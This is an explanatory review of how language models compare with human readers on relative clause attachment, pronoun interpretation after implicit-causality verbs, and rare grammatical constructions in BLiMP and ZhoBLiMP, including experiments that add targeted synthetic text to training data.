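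Both studies tested GPT-4o. It attached high in 70% of the Japanese sentences in the first study and about 33% in the second. In Spanish, the figures were 22% and 40%. The studies used different sentences, question wording and exclusions, so it is unclear which of these caused the differences. But gaps this large within one model mean that a single percentage is not a stable property of that model.

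### Beards, reporters and plausibility

People also use what they know about the world to decide who a clause describes. MultiWho tests this by making one reading implausible. In "The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard", the son is more likely to have the beard, while in "the daughter of the man who had a beard", the man is.

| English sentences | Readers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
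|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue: chose the first noun | 26.8% | 15.4% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
| Cue for the first noun: chose it | 64.1% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 57.5% |
| Cue for the second noun: chose it | 88.5% | 100% | 97.8% | 95.4% |

Lee and colleagues describe the models as rigidly following stereotypes, while people sometimes accept a reading that goes against them, such as one in which a woman has a beard. The figures fully support this only when the cue points to the second noun, which the models favoured anyway. When the cue pointed to the first noun, the models followed it 58% to 74% of the time, compared with 64% for people. Still, the cue had a larger effect on the models, raising the choice of the first noun by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 55 or more for GPT-4o and Claude, compared with 37 for people.

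*Missing the cues* (2025) reports a different pattern for eight commercial Claude and GPT models on similar English sentences. Without a cue, all eight strongly preferred low attachment. When low attachment was implausible, the Claude 3.5 models often switched to high attachment, but the GPT models rarely did. In MultiWho, by contrast, GPT-4o switched readily. The prompt format also affected the answers, which may be why the two studies disagree.

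The Turkish comparison is more careful because people and models judged the same sentences. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) used sentences with two possible readings, one more plausible than the other. In "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong", the more plausible reading is that the model ran away, since celebrities run from reporters more often than bodyguards do. Turkish puts the relative clause before both nouns.

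Karakaş analysed responses from 86 native speakers after excluding people who answered unusually quickly or slowly. They chose high attachment 26.3% of the time when plausibility favoured low attachment and 65.2% when it favoured high, a shift of 38.9 points. Separate plausibility ratings also correlated with how often readers chose high attachment in individual sentences.

For the models, Karakaş used a method that falls between surprisal and prompting. The model reads the whole ambiguous sentence x, and the researcher then compares the probabilities of two short continuations, one that states the high reading and one that states the low reading. The score of a continuation y with k tokens is its average log-probability per token:

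s(y | x) = (1/k) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model counts as attaching high if the continuation with the high reading has the larger score. Averaging over tokens keeps a longer continuation from scoring lower just because of its length. The score still depends partly on how common the words in each continuation are.

| | Plausibility favours low | Plausibility favours high | Shift in high attachment |
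|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters, adapted to Turkish | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 90% | 70% | −20 points |

Each figure for the first two models comes from 20 sentences, so the 10-point shift is a difference of two sentences. With samples that small, even a shift as large as the readers' would barely be statistically significant. Qwen3 judged 10 sentences of each kind, too few to detect a shift of that size. The strength of Qwen3's preferences did differ significantly between the two kinds, but in the wrong direction. The results show that these three models don't use plausibility as Turkish readers do, but Karakaş points out that the strongest models for Turkish were not among them.

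### Newer models

The most recent models with published attachment results are GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 release. In *Processing Effects of Code-Switching in Humans and LLMs*, Sokolova, Moskvina and Mirio e Silva studied what happens when a sentence changes language partway through. In people, such a switch may act like a pause. A pause just before the relative clause favours high attachment, while a pause after the first noun favours low attachment.

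The baseline used sentences in a single language, such as "Bill arrested the friend of the neighbor that was drinking coffee", and the researchers repeated the test 40 times. GPT-4.1 almost always attached the relative clause low in both English and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attached it low in English but had no stable preference in Spanish.

The language switch shifted the human participants' answers modestly in the expected direction. It shifted GPT-4.1's answers only when the sentence went from Spanish to English. DeepSeek's answers shifted with both kinds of switch, but the effect of going from English to Spanish was the opposite of the prediction. Models' answers to attachment questions evidently depend on features of the input that people weigh differently.

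No published test seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. Their attachment preferences could differ from those of the models above, most of which date from 2023 to 2025.

### The missing test of scaling

Comparing successive products, such as OpenAI's models, reveals little about scaling. On the same sentences, high attachment fell from 81% with GPT-3.5 to 22% with GPT-4o in Spanish, and from 79% to 27% in French. GPT-4.1 almost always attached low in Spanish, though it was tested on different sentences. French readers prefer high attachment, so one would not expect the drop in French if more text and more parameters steadily brought models closer to readers. In Japanese, however, high attachment rose from 33% to 70%, closer to readers' preference. OpenAI changed its training methods as well as its models, and it has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the cause of these shifts could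 be anything from the text to the instruction training.

No published study seems to have measured relative clause attachment while varying only the amount of training text, or while comparing model sizes within one family. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) come closest in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, which covers other difficult sentences. They gave people and 31 models from five families the same comprehension questions on seven structures. Four were garden-path structures, which lead the reader into a wrong first analysis, as in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Only 13.3% of people correctly answered no to questions of the type "Did the man hunt the deer?"

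Accuracy did not clearly rise or fall with model size on any of the seven structures, but the order of difficulty became more human-like as models grew. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest rank correlation with people, at 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Three models from the Qwen family show that a more accurate model can be less like people. As the number of parameters rose from 0.6 billion to 8 billion and then 14 billion, accuracy on garden-path sentences fell from 45% to 35.3% and then 19.5%, while people scored 25.8%. On the other three structures, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 66.3% and then 83%, while people scored 32.4%. The largest model was therefore closest to people on garden paths and furthest from them on the other structures. These results give no way to predict whether larger models would be more or less like people on relative clause attachment.

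Researchers could run a cleaner experiment in English with the eight existing Pythia models. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) reports that they range from about 70 million to 12 billion parameters and that all of them saw identical batches of text in the same order. Their developers also saved copies at many points during training. Measuring attachment in these copies would separate the effect of more text from the effect of more parameters, without instruction training to complicate the result.

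A recency bias looks like the human preference in English, so a series of models trained on Spanish or Dutch would be more useful. The test sentences would be sorted by the kind of noun, and human readers would judge the same sentences.

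## Pronouns: what people write next and how they read "he"

Most of the attachment studies compare what some people wrote with how other people read different sentences. Pronouns allow a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can use the same short sentences to test both whom people write about next and how they read "he".

### Implicit causality

After "John infuriated Bill", people expect to hear more about John, who must have done something infuriating. After "John praised Bill", they expect to hear about Bill, who must have done something praiseworthy. Linguists call this implicit causality, because the verb suggests who caused the event or feeling even though the sentence doesn't state the cause. "Infuriate" is a subject-biased verb, and "praise" is an object-biased one.

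*A Probabilistic Reconciliation of Coherence-Driven and Centering-Driven Theories of Pronoun Interpretation* (Kehler and Rohde, 2013) links the effect to the question a sentence raises. When people continued a story after a verb of this kind, they gave an explanation about 60% of the time, compared with 24% after verbs such as "saw". An explanation of why Amanda amazed Brittany will probably be about Amanda, while one of why Amanda detested Brittany will probably be about Brittany. Readers use this expectation almost at once. *A cognitive modeling approach to learning and using reference biases in language* describes a Dutch experiment in which readers slowed down just after the pronoun in sentences like "David praised Linda because he", where "he" goes against the verb's bias.

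### The same sentences with and without "he"

Rohde and Kehler (2014), in *Grammatical and Information-Structural Influences on Pronoun Production*, asked 28 students to continue stories that began with sentences such as "John infuriated Bill." Some prompts ended there, and the student chose whom to write about. Others continued with "He", and the student had to decide who "he" was. Two judges then decided whom each continuation was about, and Rohde and Kehler excluded any that either judge found ambiguous.

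| Verb | Wrote about the subject when free to choose | Read "he" as the subject | Used a pronoun for the subject | Used a pronoun for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-biased ("infuriated") | 73.0% | 90.4% | 77.5% | 26.6% |
| Object-biased ("scolded") | 26.4% | 61.6% | 80.8% | 21.7% |
| Other ("chatted with") | 54.3% | 86.1% | 85.0% | 16.5% |

After every kind of verb, students took "he" to refer to the subject more often than they chose to write about the subject. The gap is widest after object-biased verbs. When free to choose, students wrote about Bill almost three times in four, but when the prompt supplied "He", most of them took it to mean John.

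The last two columns help explain why. Students used a pronoun for the subject about 80% of the time and for the other person about 20% of the time. The verb made no significant difference, so students did not use "he" for Bill more readily after "scolded", even though readers already expect Bill after that verb.

The experiment measures reading indirectly, because the students still had to write something after "He" and the judges inferred the reading from that.

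### Calculating the reading from the writing

Kehler and Rohde explain the gap with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. Here the effect is the word "he" and the cause is the person the writer had in mind:

P(referent | pronoun) ∝ P(pronoun | referent) × P(referent)

P(referent) is the probability that the writer mentions this person next, whatever word the writer uses. P(pronoun | referent) is the probability that a writer who means this person uses a pronoun. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each candidate's result by the sum for all the candidates gives that candidate's probability.

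Suppose John is the subject of a sentence, Bill is the object, and writers are equally likely to mention either man next. Suppose also that they use a pronoun for the subject 80% of the time and for the object 30% of the time. The probability that a writer mentions John next and calls him "he" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for Bill it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that "he" means John is therefore 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. Readers would favour John even though writers mention both men equally often.

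Rohde and Kehler compared this account with two simpler ones. On the first, readers take "he" to mean whoever is likely to come next. On the second, they take it to mean whoever writers tend to use pronouns for. Putting the averages from the first table into each account gives these predictions for how often people read "he" as the subject:

| Verb | Next mention only | Pronoun use only | Bayes' rule | Observed |
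|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-biased | 73% | 74% | 89% | 90% |
| Object-biased | 26% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Other | 54% | 84% | 86% | 86% |

Rohde and Kehler made the comparison separately for each participant and each item, and Bayes' rule again fitted best. It explained 69% of the variation across participants, compared with 59% for pronoun use alone and 13% for next mention alone.

A second experiment compared active sentences with passive ones that had the same meaning, such as "Brittany was amazed by Amanda", where Amanda is still the cause but Brittany is now the subject. Writers used pronouns for the subject 87% of the time after passive sentences and 62% after active ones. Kehler and Rohde think this is because the passive marks its subject more strongly as the topic, the person the sentence is about. The formula, applied to the free continuations, predicted that people would read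 "she" as the subject 81% of the time after the active sentence and 59% after the passive. The actual figures were 74% and 60%.

The account has partly held up in other languages. In Mandarin, *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference* (Zhan, Levy and Kehler, 2020) also found that pronoun use depends on a person's grammatical role and not on the type of verb, but the passive did not increase pronoun use. Lam and Hwang (2024) concluded that readers favour the subject even more than the formula predicts. The formula's error after object-biased verbs in the table is in the same direction.

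### What text gives a learner

Both quantities on the right of the formula describe what writers do, so if the account is correct, a learner can calculate how people read a pronoun from statistics about production. This weakens the idea that readers rely on biases that writing does not contain. After "scolded", writers mention Bill more often but readers still take "he" to mean John, because these are different probabilities that both follow from the same writing habits.

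To collect those statistics, however, a learner has to know whom the writer meant by each pronoun, and text contains only the words. Rohde and Kehler needed judges to decide this, and at least one judge found the reference ambiguous in 15.7% of the continuations.

Next-word probabilities don't show how to read "he" either, even if a model predicts the word perfectly. In the invented example, the probability that "he" comes next is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. If writers instead used a pronoun 55% of the time for each man, the probability would still be 0.55, but "he" would be equally likely to mean either of them.

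When a sentence is about a man and a woman, the pronoun shows which one is meant, since "she" after "John scolded Mary" can only be Mary. But people write differently when a pronoun is unambiguous. In an earlier experiment by Rohde with such sentences, people used a pronoun 98% of the time when they referred to the subject and 77% of the time when they referred to the other person. With those rates, and both people equally likely to be mentioned next, the formula would give only a 56% chance that "he" refers to the subject. With the rates from sentences about two men, the chance is roughly 80%.

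The words after the pronoun are a better clue. After "John scolded Bill", a sentence like "He had left the gate open again" is probably about Bill. A model that perfectly predicted how people continue after "He" would write about John and Bill in the same proportions as people do, without anyone labelling the pronouns. With Spanish relative clauses, by contrast, a model that perfectly predicted Wikipedia's text would probably not have matched readers' interpretations.

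The next-mention half of the formula may be easier to learn. Kehler argues in the abstract of a talk, *Conversational Eliciture in a Bayesian Model of Language Interpretation*, that much of the complexity of interpreting pronouns comes from this half. It does not depend on pronouns, so a system might learn it without a large corpus hand-labeled with what each pronoun refers to.

### Implicit causality in language models

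Davis and van Schijndel (2020), who compared LSTMs with two transformers, also tested pronouns, using 246 verbs in prompts such as "the man accused the woman because". Implicit causality had practically no effect on the LSTMs. TransformerXL, trained on the same Wikipedia articles, assigned lower surprisal to pronouns referring to the subject after subject-biased verbs, as expected, but the verb's bias made no difference to pronouns referring to the object. GPT-2 XL showed the human pattern for both. The Wikipedia text apparently contained evidence that the LSTMs missed, though TransformerXL also had more parameters and a larger vocabulary. Davis and van Schijndel caution against using the comparison to determine which of these differences mattered.

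In *John praised Mary because he?*, Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021) found implicit causality in six English transformers, but to different degrees. BERT and a medium-sized GPT-2 favoured the object after almost every verb. The models that followed the verb's bias most closely also made mistakes when the sentence gave a reason that pointed the other way, as in "John criticised Mary because he was fed up". People take longer over such sentences but get them right.

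Chat models have a much sharper bias. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT continued with a pronoun referring to the object 95% of the time after verbs like "feared" and never after verbs like "scared". Vicuna, an open chat model, did so 91% and 1% of the time.

A model can also learn a distinction without using it in its predictions. People shift toward high attachment after object-biased verbs. The two transformers in the 2020 study did not, but in both, such a verb made the representation of "who" more similar to that of the first noun.

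### Spanish and Italian models that seemed to know nothing

Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such hidden knowledge could be brought out. They gave BERT-like models sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "the man admired the woman because ___ was there", in English, Chinese, Spanish and Italian. Verbs like "admired" affect people similarly across languages. The English and Chinese models showed the effect clearly, but the Spanish and Italian ones showed little or none.

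The amount of training text does not explain the difference. English BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens and the two Spanish models from 3 billion each. GilBERTo, an Italian model, learned from 11 billion tokens and still showed only a weak effect.

Davis and van Schijndel suspected a competing pattern. Spanish and Italian writers usually leave out a subject pronoun because the verb's ending shows who is meant. The models had learned this, so they gave any pronoun in the blank a low probability. To weaken this effect, the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on about 4,000 sentences per language, after inserting the pronouns that the writers had left out. None of these sentences contained a verb from the test.

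Italian BERT shows what happened. The table gives the average probability of the pronoun.

| Pronoun refers to | Fine-tuning | After object-biased verbs | After subject-biased verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Before | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Object | After | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Subject | Before | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Subject | After | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The effect of the verb grew from 2 points to 6 or 7. Fine-tuning on the same sentences without the added pronouns did not produce this growth, so the pronouns caused it.

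The ratios suggest that the model already had the preference before fine-tuning. A pronoun for the subject was about 1.2 times as probable after a subject-biased verb both before and after fine-tuning. The extra sentences made all the pronouns roughly three times as probable, which made a small difference large enough to see. The ratios in the other two Italian models changed somewhat, in both directions.

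After fine-tuning, one Spanish model, BETO, showed an effect for subject pronouns that it had not shown before. The other, RuPERTa, still showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the added sentences simply taught implicit causality to the models that improved.

The reverse experiment also worked. Davis and van Schijndel deleted the subject pronouns from 4,000 English sentences and fine-tuned the English models on them. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this cut the verb's effect on subject pronouns from about 12 points to about 3, while fine-tuning on the unaltered sentences cut it to about 7.

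More ordinary Spanish or Italian text would leave out subject pronouns just as often, so it would not remove the competition. A few thousand altered sentences did remove it, but they are unnatural, since an Italian writer would have omitted most of the pronouns in them. The method would therefore be a poor way to teach a model Italian, though it is good for finding out what a model knows.

### Do chat models show the human gap?

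In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour the subject more when reading "he" than when choosing whom to mention. They used 541 short sentences for each task and four chat models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and GPT-4o. They asked each question in four ways. In the first three, the model had to name one of the two people, continue the story, or answer yes or no to a question about the subject. In the fourth, they measured the probability of "yes" instead of using the model's answer.

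The table covers two patterns that people show. "Gap" means the model chose the subject more often when reading a pronoun, and "verb effect" means it chose the subject more often after subject-biased verbs.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person | Gap after subject-biased verbs only | Gap, but no clear verb effect | Almost always the subject |
| Continue the story | Gap after subject-biased verbs, reversed after object-biased ones | Gap, but no clear verb effect | Gap, but verb effect reversed |
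| Yes or no | Both | Both | Both |
| Probability of "yes" | Both | Both | Gap reversed after object-biased verbs |

Qwen showed no verb effect in the production task under any prompt, so it could not reproduce the human pattern.

The closest match to people, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the yes-or-no prompt, was uneven. Its gap between production and reading was close to the human one, at 20.8 points after subject-biased verbs and 31 after object-biased verbs, compared with about 17 and 35 in people. But the verb changed its choices by only 19.4 points in production and 9.2 in reading, compared with about 47 and 29 in people. Lam and colleagues regard this match as an isolated case, because no other combination that showed a gap came as close.

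The yes-or-no prompt also has a flaw that makes its success hard to interpret. Its production version asks whether "the pronoun of the next sentence" will refer to John, which reveals that a pronoun is coming. On the Bayesian account, this is nearly the same question as the one about reading, so a person should give nearly the same answer to both. The prompt most like the students' task, continuing the story, produced the least human-like results.

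The larger Llama was closer to people than the smaller one, but the two come from different releases and may differ in instruction training as well as size, so the comparison can't show what more text would do. GPT-4o did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama when the researchers measured the probability of "yes". All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Lam and colleagues also tried models without instruction training, but these did not follow the instructions reliably. Such models can still continue a story without instructions, which is all the students had to do. Researchers could collect many continuations of "John scolded Bill." and of "John scolded Bill. He", and have judges decide whom each one is about. They could then check whether the first set predicts the second by Bayes' rule, as it does in people. Running the same test on the saved copies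 of the Pythia models would show whether more text brings the prediction closer to the second set.

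## Rare grammatical constructions: more random text against targeted examples

BLiMP tests whether a model's probabilities follow the rules of English, while tests of attachment and pronouns compare a model's choices with people's. Overall BLiMP scores have risen since 2019 as models and their training text have grown, but on a few constructions models still do no better than guessing after trillions of tokens. For these constructions, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, kept the amount of training text the same and replaced 1% of it with documents that contained the missing construction.

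### An easy test and a hard test of one rule

Each BLiMP paradigm starts as a template that fixes the order of phrases in a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical partner. A script fills the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, which Warstadt and colleagues annotated with features such as number and the kinds of object a verb allows. The two sentences have the same number of entries and differ in at most one, so length and vocabulary have little effect on the comparison between them. Some pairs describe implausible events, such as running around glaciers, but both sentences in a pair are equally implausible.

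BLiMP compares the probabilities of the two whole sentences, and its overall score is the average accuracy across 67 paradigms. Native speakers who chose between the two sentences agreed with BLiMP's label 88.6% of the time.

Seven of the paradigms test Principle A, the rule that a reflexive such as "herself" must refer to a noun in its own clause. One that models find easy has pairs like this:

- Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne.
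- Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne.

One that they find hard has pairs like this:

- It's herself who Karen criticized.
- It's herself who criticized Karen.

In the hard pair, "herself" has moved to the front of the sentence. A reader has to put it back after "criticized" to see that Karen is the subject of its clause. Linguists call this step reconstruction, so the paradigm is named principle_A_reconstruction.

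A GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, scored 100% on the easy paradigm and 37.2% on the hard one, which is worse than guessing. The perfect score may not reflect knowledge of Principle A. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, point out that ordinary pronouns are much more common than reflexives. In one large web corpus, "her" occurs about 27 times as often as "herself", so a model can pass the easy paradigm by favouring the more common word.

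### What more text does to the average

The same GPT-2 scored 74.77% on BLiMP overall. Trained on 10 billion tokens instead, it scored 80.13%. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion training tokens, scored 84.16%. The first hundredfold increase in text added 5.4 points, or about 0.8 per doubling. The next 1,500-fold increase added 4 points, or about 0.4 per doubling, even though the larger model also had 565 times as many parameters.

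Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and fitted a regression to 134 overall BLiMP scores. For a model that reads from left to right, like GPT-2, the fitted score is

score = 77.06 − 8.9 + 0.002 × (training tokens in billions)

Such models trail those that see the words on both sides, like BERT, by 8.9 points. Each additional trillion tokens adds about 2 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

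The regression is good evidence that more text helps, but it predicts the size of the gain poorly. It predicts a rise of 0.02 points between 100 million and 10 billion tokens, where GPT-2 gained 5.4. For Llama 3 it predicts a score of about 98%. Graichen and colleagues themselves note that scores rise in a straight line only when the amount of text is on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling raises scores by a similar amount. The regression also leaves out the number of parameters, and larger models usually train on more text, so some of the effect may come from model size.

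Warstadt and colleagues separated the effects of model size and training text on a small scale. Four versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, scored within about a point of one another.

### Text and parameters varied separately in Chinese

In *ZhoBLiMP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller experiment in Chinese. Their test has 118 paradigms of 300 pairs each, and native speakers agreed with its labels 94.6% of the time. They trained transformers of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens from Chinese books. Each of these 20 models was trained on its text once.

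Accuracy rose by 14 points on average between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Between 100 million and 1 billion, most models gained more than 5 further points, and the largest gained 10. The gains nearly stopped between 1 billion and 3 billion. Gains from model size also shrank, from 5 points between 70 million and 160 million parameters to less than 1 point between 410 million and 1.4 billion.

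Training on the same text again produced much of the improvement that new text did. A model with 160 million parameters scored about 73% after one pass through 100 million tokens, 77% after three passes, and 78% after one pass through 1 billion.

The largest of these models, trained on 3 billion tokens of books, scored 83.0%. Qwen2.5, a commercial model with 32 billion parameters and far more training text, scored 82.9%. The books may have been better material for this test than Qwen2.5's training text.

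Of the 118 paradigms, 23 stayed at 70% or below in every model trained on the books. Thirteen of those 23 improved steadily with the number of parameters. The hardest groups were ellipsis, reflexives and quantifiers (words such as "more than nine"). On ellipsis, no model in the study's main comparison passed 55%, while people scored 92%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these groups also depend on context and on what a speaker implies, which could take more text or more parameters to learn.

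### What the average hides

English has paradigms that are just as stubborn. Renduchintala and Bhatia single out four.

| Paradigm | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| only_npi_scope | Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. | Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. |
| principle_A_reconstruction | It's herself who Karen criticized. | It's herself who criticized Karen. |
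| existential_there_quantifiers_2 | Each book is there disturbing Margaret. | There is each book disturbing Margaret. |
| sentential_subject_island | Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed. | Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain. |

In only_npi_scope, "ever" needs a word such as "only" that applies to the whole sentence. In the ungrammatical version, "only" is inside the relative clause. The last paradigm concerns islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of.

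The scores below are percentages. The bottom row gives the choices of the individual speakers who judged BLiMP's pairs.

| Model (parameters) | Training tokens | All 67 paradigms | only_npi_scope ("Only … ever") | principle_A_reconstruction ("It's herself who") | existential_there_quantifiers_2 ("Each book is there") | sentential_subject_island ("Who have … embarrassed") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
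| GPT-2 (124 million) | 100 million | 74.8 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 10 billion | 80.1 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 44.5 |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | Trillions | 80.0 | 44.0 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 45.4 |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 11 trillion | 81.5 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Over 15 trillion | 83.4 | 61.3 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | Over 15 trillion | 84.2 | 63.8 | 49.6 | 57.6 | 49.9 |
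| People | | 88.6 | 72 | 78 | 76 | 61 |

The two GPT-2 rows are the cleanest comparison because the network and the source of the text are the same. Training on a hundred times as much text raised the score on only_npi_scope by 37 points but did not change the scores on principle_A_reconstruction and existential_there_quantifiers_2. Llama 3 does better on the latter two, but the 70-billion-parameter version is still near chance on principle_A_reconstruction, and it trails the 8-billion version on three of the four paradigms.

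Renduchintala and Bhatia's token count for SmolLM2 needs a correction. They list both SmolLM2 models as trained on 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the collection of web pages that they used for GPT-2. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), who built the models, report in *SmolLM2* that the larger one was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. These came from roughly two passes over a mixture of quality-filtered web pages, mathematics and code, so about half are repeats. The step from GPT-2 to SmolLM2 therefore changes the kind of text as well as the amount.

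An older result also suggests that the amount of text is not the only factor. In 2019, Warstadt and colleagues tested a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens of web text, and it scored 85% on only_npi_scope. Llama 3 was trained on almost 2,000 times as much text and scored 64%. The two groups may have computed the scores slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap.

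People also find these sentences hard. Individual speakers agreed with the label on only 61% of the pairs in sentential_subject_island, so 56% is close to human performance. The grammatical sentence "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" sounds odd, and people chose its ungrammatical partner in about a quarter of judgments.

In 2019 Warstadt and colleagues had already found that more text improved accuracy on some rules much faster than on others. When they trained LSTMs on samples of up to 64 million tokens, each doubling added about 6 points on the agreement of reflexives, 0.8 on words like "ever" and 0.4 on islands. If those rates continued, they estimated, LSTMs would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest groups. GPT-2 did better than this forecast in the same paper, scoring 79% on words like "ever" and 71% on islands, against the LSTM's 52% and 47%. The forecast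 assumed a constant gain per doubling in one kind of network, and GPT-2 differed in design as well as in training text.

### Learning curves that fall

More text can also lower a score. Bunzeck and Zarrieß tracked ten models' scores on every BLiMP paradigm during training. They trained four small models themselves on 10 or 100 million tokens of varied English, including speech to children. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They tested each model 19 times during one pass through its training text, including ten times in the first tenth, and sorted the score curves by shape.

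| Shape of the curve | Small models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast early gain, then level | 33% | 46% |
| Slow start, sudden gain, then level | 12% | 13% |
| Dip, then recovery | 12% | 4% |
| Level throughout | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting decline, or no stable level | 27% | 22% |

Bunzeck and Zarrieß assigned the shapes partly by eye, so the percentages are approximate. Larger Pythia models had fewer curves of the last kind, but the share was still 15% to 20%. This doesn't show in the overall scores, because a rise in one paradigm offsets a fall in another.

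A rise in one score and a fall in another sometimes have the same cause. In one BLiMP paradigm, "that" is correct ("Christina forgot that all plays that win worry Dana") and "who" is wrong. In a related one, "what" is correct ("Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore") and "that" is wrong. A model that always chose "that" would score 100% on the first paradigm and 0% on the second. The GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens scored 97.5% and 23.8%. A preference for "that" would explain these scores better than partial knowledge of a rule, which their average of 61% might suggest.

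Accuracy on the reconstruction paradigm also declined, after an early rise, when Renduchintala and Bhatia trained GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens. This may be because English text has many sentences like "It's Karen who won", in which the verb directly follows "who". "It's herself who criticized Karen" has the same shape, so each new example of the common pattern may strengthen the model's preference for this ungrammatical sentence.

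On several groups of Chinese paradigms, accuracy dipped at around 100 million tokens and then recovered. Liu and colleagues traced one dip to a question in which "any man" is ungrammatical but "that man" is grammatical. The model first learned to expect "any" from the phrase alone, and only later learned that the question rules it out.

### Replacing 1% of the text

If language models learn rare constructions poorly because ordinary text hardly contains them, a small number of sentences with those constructions should help more than a large amount of random text. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested this in five steps.

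1. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, which it read 20 times. This was the baseline.
2. They picked the nine paradigms on which the baseline scored below 50% and wrote out the pattern of the grammatical sentence for each. For reconstruction the pattern is "It's", a reflexive, a word such as "who", a subject and a verb phrase.
3. They had a much larger language model, GPT-OSS 120B, write documents that each contained a sentence with that pattern. The instructions set a random genre, from legal documents to poetry, listed a few common words to include and forbade any mention of grammar.
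4. They replaced 1 million of the 100 million tokens with these documents and trained a new GPT-2 from scratch. They did this separately for each of the nine paradigms. Only about 3,000 sentences in the million tokens show the target construction.
5. They trained one more GPT-2 with 1% of random synthetic text. If machine-written prose improved the scores by itself, this control would improve too.

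The control scored close to the baseline overall but below it on six of the nine paradigms. Scores rose on eight of the nine with targeted text.

The models aimed at other paradigms can serve as further controls, since 1% of their training text was also synthetic. For any one paradigm, ten of the eleven models were trained without documents written for it. The third column gives the lowest and highest scores among those ten.

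| Paradigm | Baseline | Ten models without targeted text | Model with targeted text | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only_npi_scope | 20.9 | 17.0–45.4 | 69.4 | 72 |
| existential_there_quantifiers_2 | 23.4 | 6.5–23.4 | 51.8 | 76 |
| wh_vs_that_with_gap_long_distance ("what every cashier … wore") | 23.8 | 23.3–33.3 | 41.2 | 75 |
| matrix_question_npi_licensor_present ("Should Monica ever grin?") | 30.8 | 19.2–38.3 | 44.2 | 98 |
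| principle_A_reconstruction | 37.2 | 28.1–50.8 | 78.9 | 78 |
| sentential_subject_island | 40.4 | 31.3–49.5 | 52.2 | 61 |
| left_branch_island_echo_question ("David would cure what snake?") | 45.3 | 36.2–55.9 | 63.2 | 91 |
| coordinate_structure_constraint_complex_left_branch ("What lights could Spain sell and Andrea discover?") | 46.5 | 40.7–56.2 | 62.4 | 90 |
| principle_A_c_command ("A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves") | 49.0 | 44.9–51.9 | 46.0 | 86 |

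On eight paradigms, the model trained on targeted text beat all ten others. This is unlikely to be chance, so the examples did have an effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because scores vary widely between the models that had no relevant examples. The targeted model beat the best of the others by at least 24 points on only_npi_scope, reconstruction and existential_there_quantifiers_2, and by 3 to 8 points on the remaining five.

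Scores can change a lot between mixtures, as in one paradigm outside the nine, which consists of pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". The baseline scored 55.1%, while the model trained on extra questions like "David would cure what snake?" scored 97.1%, although those questions have nothing to do with "only" or "ever". Each mixture has only one score, so it is unclear how much of such a change would recur in a second training run.

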